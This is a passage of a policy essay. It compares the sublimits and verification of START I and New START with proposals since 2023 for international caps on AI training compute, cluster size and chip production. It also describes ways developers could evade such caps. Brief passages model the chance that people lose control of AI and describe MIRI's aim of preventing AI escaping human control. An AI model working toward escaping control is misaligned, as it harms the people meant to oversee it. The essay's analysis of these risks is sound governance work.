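New START cost less to carry out than START I, but part of the saving came from easier rules for eliminating weapons, which have nothing to do with sublimits. According to the Congressional Research Service, a country eliminating a bomber under START I had to cut off the tail, remove the wings and cut the rest of the fuselage in two, while New START required only one of these steps. To eliminate a mobile launcher under START I, a country had to cut 0.78 metres off the vehicle so that it would be too short to carry a missile. Under New START, it could remove the launch equipment, repaint the vehicle and use it for something else.

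A treaty could adopt either the easier rules or the strict ones, with or without sublimits. In 2002 Russia wanted strict rules for SORT, but the United States refused, partly because its officials did not want to pay for destroying launchers.

Freedom to mix also saved money by letting each government retire the weapons it valued least. With that freedom, Russia did not have to build the hundreds of single-warhead missiles it would have needed to match the United States under START II.

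It also let the United States sign New START before deciding exactly what to cut. The Pentagon's plan of May 2010 allowed for up to 420 ICBMs, 240 SLBMs and 60 bombers, a total of 720, which was 20 over the limit. Gates and Mullen told senators they saw no reason to settle the final force with seven years still to go. Several members of Congress wanted to keep all 450 ICBM silos, and Congress withheld half the money for a study of eliminating some of them until the Pentagon submitted its plan. In April 2014, the Pentagon announced that it would keep all 450 and leave 50 empty. If the treaty had set a separate limit on ICBM launchers, the administration might have had to win the argument over silos before the Senate voted in 2010, when New START passed with only a few votes to spare.

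### Less to verify

The Arms Control Association's *New START Verification* (2010) argues that only a treaty's limits can justify its verification provisions. By this reasoning, negotiators who drop a limit can also drop the inspections that went with it. New START's negotiators did this when they ended the monitoring at Votkinsk and most of the exchange of test data.

But the simpler limits also added work. As Gottemoeller pointed out in September 2010, inspectors now had to confirm the actual number of warheads on a missile, which START I had not required. The parties also had to report changes to individual missiles and bombers, and they exchanged more than 10,300 notifications in the first five years, or between five and six a day.

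Simpler limits explain little of the fall in the number of inspections. Each visit covered more, and there were fewer sites because Russia had closed many of its facilities and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had given up their weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* suggests that each side may also have had more confidence in the other's intentions after the Cold War.

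The sublimit on mobile missiles made its later removal safer, because American inspectors had spent 15 years tracking Russia's mobile missiles under START I. The Congressional Research Service lists the knowledge they gained as one reason the United States was willing to relax the rules.

Lighter verification is a doubtful way to reach deeper cuts, because the same amount of cheating matters more as forces shrink. A hundred hidden warheads would equal 1.7 per cent of START I's ceiling but 6.5 per cent of New START's.

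### What a sublimit costs and what it buys

Suppose a country would choose to put *x* warheads on some kind of missile, and a treaty sets a sublimit of *S* on that kind. If *x* is no larger than *S*, the sublimit does not bind. The country keeps the force it wanted, and its rival gains no immediate safety. If *x* is larger, the country must move *x* − *S* warheads to weapons it likes less. Let *c* be the cost to the country of moving each warhead, and *b* the value of the move to its rival. The net gain to the two countries together is then

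(*b* − *c*) × (*x* − *S*).

The sublimit is worth having only if *b* is larger than *c*. For example, a treaty might set a ceiling of 1,000 warheads with a sublimit of 200 on MIRVed missiles in silos, and moving a warhead from a silo to a submarine might cost the owner $40 million.

| Silo warheads the owner wants | Value to the rival of each warhead moved | Warheads moved | Cost to the owner | Value to the rival | Net result |
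|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | Any | 0 | $0 | $0 | No change |
| 300 | $25 million | 100 | $4 billion | $2.5 billion | Loss of $1.5 billion |
| 300 | $70 million | 100 | $4 billion | $7 billion | Gain of $3 billion |

In the last case, the rival could offer the owner a concession worth between $4 billion and $7 billion, and both would be better off. In the middle case, no concession the rival would make could cover the owner's cost, so a demand for the sublimit could only delay or prevent the treaty.

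The same numbers show how sublimits can get in the way of deeper cuts. If the two countries halve the ceiling to 500 and reduce the sublimit in proportion, it falls to 100. An owner that still wants 300 warheads in silos, because it is retiring older weapons elsewhere, must move 200 of them at a cost of $8 billion, twice what the sublimit cost before. The cost would not rise if the owner wanted to shrink every part of its force at the same rate, but countries rarely do.

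The model leaves out the future. A sublimit that does not constrain the owner today can still prevent a later build-up, which protects the rival and takes an option away from the owner. In 1987 Akhromeyev refused a ceiling of 3,300 ICBM warheads even though he said the Soviet Union would never exceed it. The model also assumes that only the rival becomes safer. An owner whose missiles become harder to destroy in a first strike is safer too, which lowers *c*. But *b* can be negative if the sublimit pushes warheads into weapons that are easier to destroy.

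### START I's sublimits at a ceiling of 1,550

New START's warhead ceiling was 25.8 per cent of START I's. If the negotiators had reduced START I's warhead sublimits by the same proportion, each side could have had up to 1,266 warheads on missiles, with no more than 398 on heavy ICBMs and 284 on mobile ICBMs. The table compares these numbers with the 2014 American plan for forces under New START, the Congressional Research Service's estimate of the force Russia might have after meeting the treaty's limits, and estimates for early 2026.

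| Warheads on | Scaled sublimit | United States, planned | United States, 2026 | Russia, projected | Russia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ICBMs and SLBMs | 1,266 | 1,490 | 1,370 | 1,267 | 1,596 |
| Heavy ICBMs | 398 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Mobile ICBMs | 284 | 0 | 0 | 367 | 558 |

The missile sublimit would have caused the United States more trouble than Russia at the time, because the American plan exceeded it by 224 warheads and the Russian projection by one.

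The effect of a missile sublimit would have depended on how bombers were counted. A sublimit of 1,266 would leave 284 of the 1,550 warheads for bombers. Under New START's rule, the 60 American bombers would count as one warhead each, so the sublimit would have lowered the overall ceiling to 1,326. Under START I's rule, the planned 41 B-52s would count as ten warheads each and the 19 B-2s as one each, for a total of 429. That would leave only 1,121 warheads for missiles, so a sublimit of 1,266 would have no effect.

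The heavy-missile sublimit would have required almost no extra cuts from Russia. Russia had about 680 warheads on heavy missiles in 2010, but it was already retiring the missiles because of their age. START I's rules would have counted the remaining 40 or so SS-18s at their full ten warheads each, or about 400 in all, against a scaled sublimit of 398.

The limit on mobile missiles is the one that would have required Russia to reorganise its force. In 2010 Russia had only 193 warheads on mobile missiles, within the limit of 284, but it had just begun to deploy the Yars. Mobile missiles carried 10 per cent of Russia's missile warheads then and carry about 35 per cent now. To comply today, Russia would have to take 274 warheads off them.

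If only the mobile sublimit applied, Russia could keep most of these warheads in service without building anything. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists estimates that each Bulava, Russia's newest submarine missile, carries four warheads but could carry six. Filling the Bulavas on the seven submarines in service would take 224 of the 274 warheads, and the other 50 would have to go into silos. Each submarine would then carry 96 warheads instead of 64, and Russia keeps few of its submarines at sea. The sublimit would move warheads from missiles that can disperse to submarines in port and fixed silos, the opposite of what sublimits are for.

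An American demand for this sublimit in 2010 would therefore have threatened Russia's main missile programme and made the United States little safer, or even made a crisis more dangerous. Agreement at 1,550 would probably have been harder to reach, and Russia might have held out for a higher number. By contrast, a heavy-missile sublimit of 398 would have required Russia to give up almost nothing in 2010, and it would now limit how many Sarmats Russia could deploy. Russia would still have wanted something in return, and American negotiators did not think the limit was worth a concession.

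### Did the limits bring the numbers down?

START I's sublimits did not stop either side from cutting. They remained in force until December 2009, but by the middle of that year the United States had reduced its operationally deployed force to 2,126 warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service. Russia's total under START I's counting rules had fallen below 4,000. Because the sublimits stayed at their 1991 levels, they stopped constraining either side long before they expired.

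The events of 2001 and 2002 also count against a simple link between freedom to mix and deeper cuts. Bush announced his range before the SORT talks began, so the treaty's simplicity cannot have produced it. Putin wanted a treaty with START I's rules and a limit of 1,500, which would have been more complicated than SORT and had a lower limit.

Most of the reductions have other explanations: the end of the Cold War, the age of Russia's missiles and Russia's tight budgets. In 2010 the Congressional Research Service expected Russia to fall to about 400 deployed delivery vehicles whether or not New START entered into force, and Russia was already below the treaty's warhead limit when the treaty took effect. The end of the Cold War also helps explain why the United States stopped asking for sublimits, so simpler limits and deeper cuts may have appeared together mainly because they had the same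 cause.

The day after Obama and Medvedev signed New START, Ford, who had served in the George W. Bush administration, wrote that treaties "don't really drive numbers down". He argued that they record decisions the parties are already willing to make, and that transparency helps a government judge whether it can safely accept a lower number. If he is right, dropping sublimits could make an agreement quicker to write but could do little to deepen the cuts.

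In a 2009 speech reported in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Gottemoeller* (2009), Gottemoeller said New START would combine START's predictability with the Moscow Treaty's flexibility, and called it "an essential step on the path to deeper reductions". Kristensen was more cautious, saying in *Senate Approval of New START Moves Nuclear Arms Control Forward* that it potentially opened the way to further negotiations. Brooks argued in 2020 that New START would be the last treaty of its kind between the United States and Russia, and so far he has been right. The treaty ran for its full 15 years without a successor, even though it left each side free to choose its own forces.

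Ford's argument explains how the parties chose their ceilings better than it explains what they did afterwards. Russia's warhead count rose above New START's limit in 2016 but was back under it by the 2018 deadline. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists attributes the reduced loads on the SS-18 and the Bulava to that limit, and together these reductions keep about 424 warheads off Russian missiles. Russia would not have needed to leave so many places empty if it had merely written its existing plans into the treaty.

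Freedom to mix probably helped with this, because Russia could meet the limit by removing warheads from whichever missiles it liked, and keep building the Yars. The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the original claim. Dropping sublimits, especially those on mobile and MIRVed ICBMs, made it easier for Russia to accept and keep to a ceiling that both governments were already willing to consider, but it does not explain why they were willing.

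### What the simpler treaties gave up

Some of the later cuts were smaller than they looked. Ford noted that a party already at 1,700 warheads, the bottom of SORT's range, would have to remove only 150, or 8.8 per cent, to meet New START's ceiling. He also calculated that the United States could deploy 1,922 weapons by putting a single warhead on every missile it then had and loading its bombers fully. START I had also discounted bombers, though its missile sublimit reduced the effect.

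The Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* pointed out that New START dropped START I's ban on ballistic missiles launched from aircraft. A bomber carrying such a missile would count as one warhead even if the missile held several, although it would arrive far faster than a bomb or cruise missile. During the talks, a Moscow publication had suggested that Russia buy missiles of this kind. Russia has not put them on its heavy bombers, which carry only cruise missiles and bombs according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' list for 2026, so the gap in the treaty had little effect on the forces Russia built.

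A more serious drawback is that New START's cuts were easier to reverse than START I's. Kristensen pointed out in 2010 that New START did not require either side to destroy any warheads, which helps explain why both can now redeploy so many. Sublimits alone would not have prevented this. START I's cuts were harder to reverse mainly because of its rules on destroying launchers and removing warheads from missiles, and negotiators could have kept those rules while still letting each side choose its mix of forces.

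Russia's return to MIRVed ICBMs follows directly from freedom to mix. The United States chose single-warhead ICBMs anyway, and Brookings' *New START and U.S. National Security* noted that an attacker would still face almost as many American targets, with only 30 to 50 fewer silos.

The American choice may not last. Billingslea (2025) urged the Senate Foreign Relations Committee to plan for several warheads on each Sentinel, the missile that will replace the Minuteman III, and to consider a road-mobile ICBM. New START would have allowed both, as long as the totals stayed under its ceilings.

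## Compute caps proposed since 2023 and what each one limits

START I, SORT and New START all set national totals, which left the parties to argue about how freely each side could choose its mix of weapons within them. Most proposals for an international cap on AI computing power, or compute, limit the compute that goes into one AI model or the number of chips that work together in one place, rather than a country's total.

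No international cap is in force. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier", or control how fast the most capable AI advances. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *How to pace the US frontier* with ideas for American regulation that they thought could come before an international agreement. In September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses. President Trump rejected a slowdown almost at once, saying America must stay ahead of China. According to Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, the executive who had proposed pacing conceded that the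 United States and China might not be able to agree on a limit they could verify. Two months later, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant or how it would work.

### Why compute

Developers train an AI model by running calculations over large amounts of data until the model performs well. They measure the compute in a training run by its total FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, though *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) points out that this is an observed pattern, not a scientific law.

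Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced ones, and three firms make the high-speed memory. Inspectors could track chips from a handful of factories, much as American monitors counted missiles at the factory gate in Votkinsk.

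Compute is a stand-in for what governments want to limit, as launchers were in the SALT talks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, while a developer can estimate in advance how many floating-point operations (FLOP) the training will use. Some laws already use this measure. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP but does not ban them.

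The drawback of a fixed cap is that it permits more capable models as training methods improve. If past trends continue, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability will fall by two-thirds each year.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has instead suggested limits based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Such a limit would catch some improvements in method that a FLOP limit misses. Pachocki acknowledged that it would not cover advances made after the initial training and that companies' scores are hard to compare. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but think developers could cheat, for example with a model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly.

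### Three things a cap can limit

A per-run cap limits the compute used to train any single model. A cluster limit restricts the number of chips an operator can link together, or their combined speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A compute budget limits the total compute a country uses in a period, or its total stock of chips.

These limits restrict different things. If a treaty allowed 10²⁵ FLOP per run, 10¹⁹ FLOP/s per cluster and 10²⁶ FLOP a year per country, each programme below would break one limit and comply with the other two.

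| Training in one year | FLOP in each run | Speed of each cluster (FLOP/s) | Total FLOP | Limit broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run lasting 60 days | 5 × 10²⁵ | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10²⁵ | Per-run cap |
| One run lasting two days | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10²⁴ | Cluster limit |
| Fifty runs on separate clusters, lasting 60 days each | 5 × 10²⁴ | 9.6 × 10¹⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | Compute budget |

A per-run cap is like a limit on the power of each missile with no limit on the number of missiles. Countries have freedom to mix only when a cap sets a total they can divide among uses. If the only limit were a total of 10²⁶ FLOP, a country could do one training run of that size, do a hundred runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, or skip training and use its chips to run existing models for customers.

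### From the drafts of 2023 to the current thresholds

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is one of the earliest draft treaties to cap compute. It would have banned AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and required governments to regulate those above 10²¹. The parties would have met in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban, and Miotti expected the thresholds to fall as training methods improved. A new international agency could have lifted the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely.

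Miotti drew partly on a slightly earlier proposal, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, a joint international laboratory would have developed all models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could have developed one above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight more recent proposals. Four specify thresholds: the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025); *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and others, 2025); and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025). The other four focus on verification. The table gives the thresholds as Koopmanschap and Barten list them.

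| Proposal | Training runs banned above | Training runs licensed or monitored above | Clusters banned above | Clusters licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for post-training) | 10²² FLOP | – | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

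Each of these proposals limits individual training runs or computing clusters, and none caps a country's total compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of a ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny, so that entry is less firm than it looks.

The thresholds of the proposed bans differ by a factor of 1,000, and Miotti's rose by that much between the 2023 draft and *A Narrow Path*. By the middle of 2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The lowest ban would therefore require developers to train smaller models than they already had, while a ban at 10²⁷ would allow models larger than most of those.

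One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100 chip, about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Aguirre's speed limit would allow clusters of about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the limit in *A Narrow Path* would allow about 10,000. At full speed, the largest cluster Aguirre allows would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 116 days. The largest under *A Narrow Path* would need more than three years, so its speed limit would usually constrain a developer before its per-run cap did. Real training runs would take longer because chips rarely work at full speed.

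A developer might get around a cluster limit by spreading one training run over several clusters. This used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange so much data, but Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research from Google DeepMind that cut the necessary bandwidth by a factor of about 100. A cluster limit therefore needs a rule for counting chips that work on the same model in different buildings.

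A cap also has to apply to clusters that inspectors can find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably spot a facility with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A facility with 1,000 has the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. The thresholds in the two bans on cluster speed are therefore at or above the size that satellites can detect, if nobody is trying to hide the building. All the licensing and monitoring thresholds are below that size, and governments would have to enforce them mainly with sales records, chip registers and informants.

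### The layered draft of November 2025

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the risk of AI escaping human control. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, AI much more capable than people at every intellectual task, until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades. In their draft, the United States and China lead a coalition and start as the only members of its governing council, where each has a veto. The draft has more layers than any other proposal in the table because they expected developers to get around any single limit.

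The central rule in Scher and colleagues' proposal bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about three times as much to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and because they wanted a margin in case training methods improved.

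Developers would need approval for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. They would have to hand over their code, give supervised access to their data and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing before training began. Through these rules, the coalition's technical staff could see whether methods were improving despite the restrictions, and lower the thresholds if they were. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission. Sixteen H100s take about a week to reach that level, so hobbyists would be unlikely to cross it by accident.

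A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP covers post-training, the further training a model gets after its initial training. It is aimed at models that existed before the agreement, many of which are larger than the new ban would allow. Anyone can download some of these models, and governments could not realistically stop people from using them, but they could stop developers from using large amounts of compute to make the models more capable.

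The cluster rule requires governments to put every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility within 120 days, and to update a register of them every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed, with a less precise but faster form of arithmetic, would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. An undeclared cluster small enough to be legal would therefore be too slow for a banned training run. Scher and colleagues admit that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. The rule does not limit how many declared chips a country can have.

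Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use inside the declared facilities would show whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. If inspectors could not tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues considered destroying chips instead, which would give other countries more time to respond if one party left the agreement. They decided against it because the chips were too useful for safe purposes and the right to keep using them would encourage countries to join.

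The last layer restricts research, including work on better training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways to train a model outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues say they are "not excited" about this, but think the other limits would fail without it. If methods continued to improve threefold each year, the coalition would have to lower the ban from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in just over four years, and the limit of 16 chips to one chip in two and a half years, to prevent models from becoming more capable. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

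Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, agrees that a cap on training compute would not stop progress by itself, because data and methods would keep improving. Finke focuses more on how such a cap would end. The parties would raise it in steps as AI became safer to develop, and raising it far enough would effectively end the agreement.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an undated version of the draft from If Anyone Builds It, has the same thresholds but different decision rules. Its governing council has 15 members and takes most decisions by majority vote, so neither the United States nor China has a veto. If the agency does not respond to a planned training run within 30 days or ask for more time, the developer can go ahead.

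### What the draft takes from START I

Scher and colleagues cite START I as a precedent for several of these rules. Its central limits show that governments can accept a limit below what they already have, as a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would require. The two sides told each other where their weapons were, which is the model for the register of chips. START I kept ICBMs away from space-launch sites to make monitoring easier, and under the draft, governments would similarly keep AI chips apart from other computers. The two sides also exchanged missile test data, which is a precedent for sharing information on how chips are being used.

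All of this comes from START I's verification methods and the cuts it required, not from its division of a total into sublimits. The draft sorts training runs by size but does not limit how many a country can carry out. If inspectors approved every one, a country could complete 10,000 runs of 10²³ FLOP each, for a total of 10²⁷ FLOP.

Another of the draft's precedents, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, is closer to a per-run cap. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit each underground nuclear test to 150 kilotons, but they did not cap the number of tests.

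### Production caps, budgets and allowances

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only two include a cap on chip production. Al Ramiah and colleagues list production quotas among the tools a government could use. Scher and colleagues would let the governing council limit the number of AI chips made worldwide each year, allowing enough to replace old chips and expand modestly for approved uses. They want to prevent a country from building up a large stock, leaving the agreement and then quickly training a banned model. New START's ceiling of 800 on launchers and bombers had a similar purpose. But their draft limits world production, not each country's total, and has no rule for dividing the chips among countries.

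Finke had the same worry about a sudden exit and recommended that a country give four months' notice before it withdraws. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long.

Al Ramiah and colleagues also describe a budget for each chip. The chip would count its own operations and stop, or slow down sharply, when it reached its licensed limit. Its owner would then have to ask a regulator or a treaty body for a new licence. Manufacturers could add a basic version to existing chips through a software update, perhaps within a year, though a well-funded owner might be able to disable it or forge a licence. These licences would not prevent a large training run, because a developer could split it among many chips that each stay within their limit. A treaty body could, however, create a national budget by fixing the total FLOP it licenses in each country.

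The proposal closest to a START I sublimit, Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), would limit the share of its compute that an AI company can use to make its models more capable, for example to 15 per cent. The company could use the rest to serve customers or do safety research. It would publish a breakdown of its compute use, which an independent auditor would check. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

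On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) give an example of a company that spends 64 per cent of its compute on research that makes models more capable. Another 2 per cent serves customers but also produces training material, which brings the total to 66 per cent. They acknowledge that this research is hard to separate from other research, and they count any work that serves both purposes as capability research.

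The Soviet percentage limit of 1985 worked in the same way, but it applied within a fixed total. The companies would have no ceiling on their total compute, so the amount they could use for research would rise with every chip they bought. The company in the example could return to its original level of research compute once its total had grown 4.4 times, which would take a little over two years if the total doubled every year.

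None of these proposals sets a compute budget for each country, and agreeing on one would be hard because the United States and China start so far apart. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts American AI compute at about nine times China's. If the United States has 90 units and China has 10, an equal ceiling of 50 would require the United States to give up 40 while allowing China to grow fivefold. Cutting both countries by half would leave them with 45 and 5, and would write the American lead into a treaty. American and Soviet negotiators faced the same choice between equal totals and equal cuts, but their forces were much closer in size.

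The proposals also lack tradable allowances, which would let one country sell part of its budget to another. The closest provision is in the draft by Scher and colleagues, which normally allows parties to sell AI chips to one another, with the coalition tracking each sale. The buyer gets more chips but no right to a larger training run, since the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is the same for everyone.

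## Whether a compute cap should let each party choose its mix

A treaty could cap the compute that the United States and China each use in a year and let each country divide its budget as it likes among large training runs, small ones, post-training, research experiments and inference (running finished models for users). Or it could add sublimits, such as a maximum size for a single run or a maximum share for research. No published proposal seems to frame the choice this way, so the comparison with START I and New START is new, though several proposals and studies are relevant to parts of it.

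### What a total leaves open

A budget of 10²⁷ FLOP would pay for one training run of that size, a thousand runs of 10²⁴, or no training at all. A ceiling on chips leaves the choice wider still. Take a million H100-equivalents, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and achieving 40 per cent of that on average. In a year they perform

10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

Working together, the chips would take about 42 minutes to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training, and 29 days to reach 10²⁷. Their owner could also keep them on one run for the whole year, or for two. A chip ceiling therefore limits how fast a country can train but not how large its largest run can be.

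Even the yearly total depends on a counting rule. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) rates the H100 at 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, less than a seventh of the figure above. It appears to use the speed of the chip's general-purpose circuits, although AI training runs mostly on faster circuits built for matrix arithmetic. At that rate, the same million chips would yield 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. A treaty would have to specify which speed counts, just as START I had to specify how many warheads each type of missile carried.

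START I's limit of 1,540 warheads on heavy missiles meant 154 missiles with ten warheads each. The same warheads could have gone on 1,540 single-warhead missiles, so the number of warheads per missile could vary tenfold. In the first compute example, concentration varies a thousandfold, and no physical limit like the size of a missile stops a party from putting its whole budget into one run.

Concentrating compute also has different effects from concentrating warheads. A country that put ten warheads in each silo gave its rival a more tempting target, so spreading them out could make both sides safer. A government that replaces one large training run with a thousand small ones gives up its most capable model, because the small models together do not match the large one. A limit on run size is therefore a real sacrifice, unless the government also fears what the large model might do.

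A lower total can't replace a sublimit on training, because any total that lets one large company serve its customers also leaves room for a very large training run. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI was handling about 2.5 billion prompts a day at roughly 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP each, or 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year. A budget small enough to rule out any run above 10²⁵ FLOP would cover about five days of those prompts.

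### Why each party might want to choose

Countries want different things from AI. Chan (2026), in *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge*, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, education and government services rather than aim for artificial general intelligence. American developers put much of their compute into building better models. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites the accounts of one leading company, which spent at least 73 per cent of its compute budget on things other than serving paying customers.

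An equal limit on research and training could therefore fall almost entirely on the United States, as START I's sublimits fell mainly on the Soviet Union. Suppose each country has 10²⁸ FLOP a year, and the United States uses 70 per cent of it for research and training while China uses 30 per cent. A sublimit of 40 per cent would make the United States move 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to other uses and China none. China would still lose the freedom to exceed 40 per cent if its plans changed, just as the Soviet Union would have lost some freedom under the ICBM sublimit that Akhromeyev refused.

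The two countries would not actually start with equal totals. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. A percentage sublimit would preserve that advantage in research, while an equal sublimit in FLOP would remove much of it. Negotiators would have to decide how much of the advantage to preserve in every category they created, after already deciding this for the total.

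Uses of compute also change quickly. Gan quotes Anthropic as calling its compute "a single, fungible pool", which the company can shift between paying customers, its own staff, research and building new models. A treaty that fixed the shares in early 2024 would have come just before OpenAI's o1 model showed that using more compute for inference could produce much better answers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report of four units of inference for each unit of training and expects the balance to move further towards inference. START I's sublimits stopped constraining anyone long before they expired, but outdated sublimits on compute could block harmless uses that nobody foresaw.

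Every category also needs a definition. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers already disagree about whether a compute threshold should count only pre-training, the long first stage of training, or also post-training and inference. These activities also overlap. A developer can have a finished model write millions of worked solutions and then train the next model on them. Generating those solutions counts as inference under one definition and training under another.

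Lifland and colleagues would require companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on outside customers, but they saw that a developer could get around this rule. It could serve a friendly outside firm, count the work as inference, and buy the output back as training data. They therefore propose two more rules, which forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on customers' data. They also doubt that a regulator could separate safety research from research that makes models more capable, since most projects mix the two. Neither problem arises under a cap on total compute, which counts every FLOP the same.

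### Why some uses might need their own limit

A plain total counts every FLOP the same, even though some uses of compute are more dangerous than others. A company could use 10²⁶ FLOP to answer tax questions with an old model without making the world's most capable AI any more capable. The same amount in one training run could produce a model stronger than any existing one. Post-training can add even more capability per FLOP. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that the extra training that teaches a model to reason at length can take very little compute and still improve its performance significantly. This supports the separate, lower limit that Scher and colleagues put on post-training.

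Gan's paper tries to quantify the effect of the mix. In its main scenario, a company devotes 50 per cent of its compute to making models more capable, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. The company takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts, and Gan assumes a 75 per cent chance that people lose control of AI during that time. If the company moves some compute from customers to safety research, most of it early, the chance falls to 51 per cent. Its total compute stays the same, and customers lose 11.5 per cent of the value of the services they would have received over the period.

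Gan built the scenario from other people's judgments of risk and does not offer the percentages as estimates. The model also assumes that safety research works. But it shows how two countries with equal budgets could create very different levels of danger. Gan also finds that a company loses little by committing to fixed shares in advance, unless its safety research also makes models more capable. This exception matters because Lifland and colleagues expect most research to improve both safety and capabilities.

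A second argument for sublimits is that chips can switch quickly between inference and training. Putting warheads back on American missiles would take months or years, but a data centre operator only has to load different software. Under a treaty with no limit beyond the overall cap, a country that had kept a million chips on inference for years could switch them all to training and complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP within a month.

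This makes sublimits more desirable but also weaker. A sublimit on inference and training would hold only while both parties obeyed it, and the chips would still be there if one party stopped. Lifland and colleagues call this accumulated compute "dry tinder", because it could allow very fast AI progress once an agreement collapsed. Their favoured plan, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, has governments delay superintelligence until 2040. It includes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which each side could destroy the other's chips, to discourage either from leaving the agreement.

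*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the same problem for two countries that pause development while their stocks of chips grow. The more compute a cheater has, the sooner a secret project reaches the point where both countries stopped, and the less time the other side has to respond. In the paper's example, cooperation remains worthwhile for both countries through month 18.9. Verified safety research on both sides extends this to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. The exact months depend on the example, but simple arithmetic shows the mechanism: if a stock of a million chips doubled every six months, the 29-day run would take about a week after one year.

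A limit on how compute is used therefore cannot replace a limit on total compute. A limit on the total would restrain a sudden build-up, much as New START's ceilings on missiles and launchers did.

### When one use can replace another

Sublimits work best when a party cannot get the same result from an unrestricted category. With compute it often can. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, reviews evidence that ten times as much inference on a task often improves performance as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. Ord suggests a rule of thumb in powers of ten:

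effective size = power of ten of pre-training + 0.7 × power of ten of extra inference.

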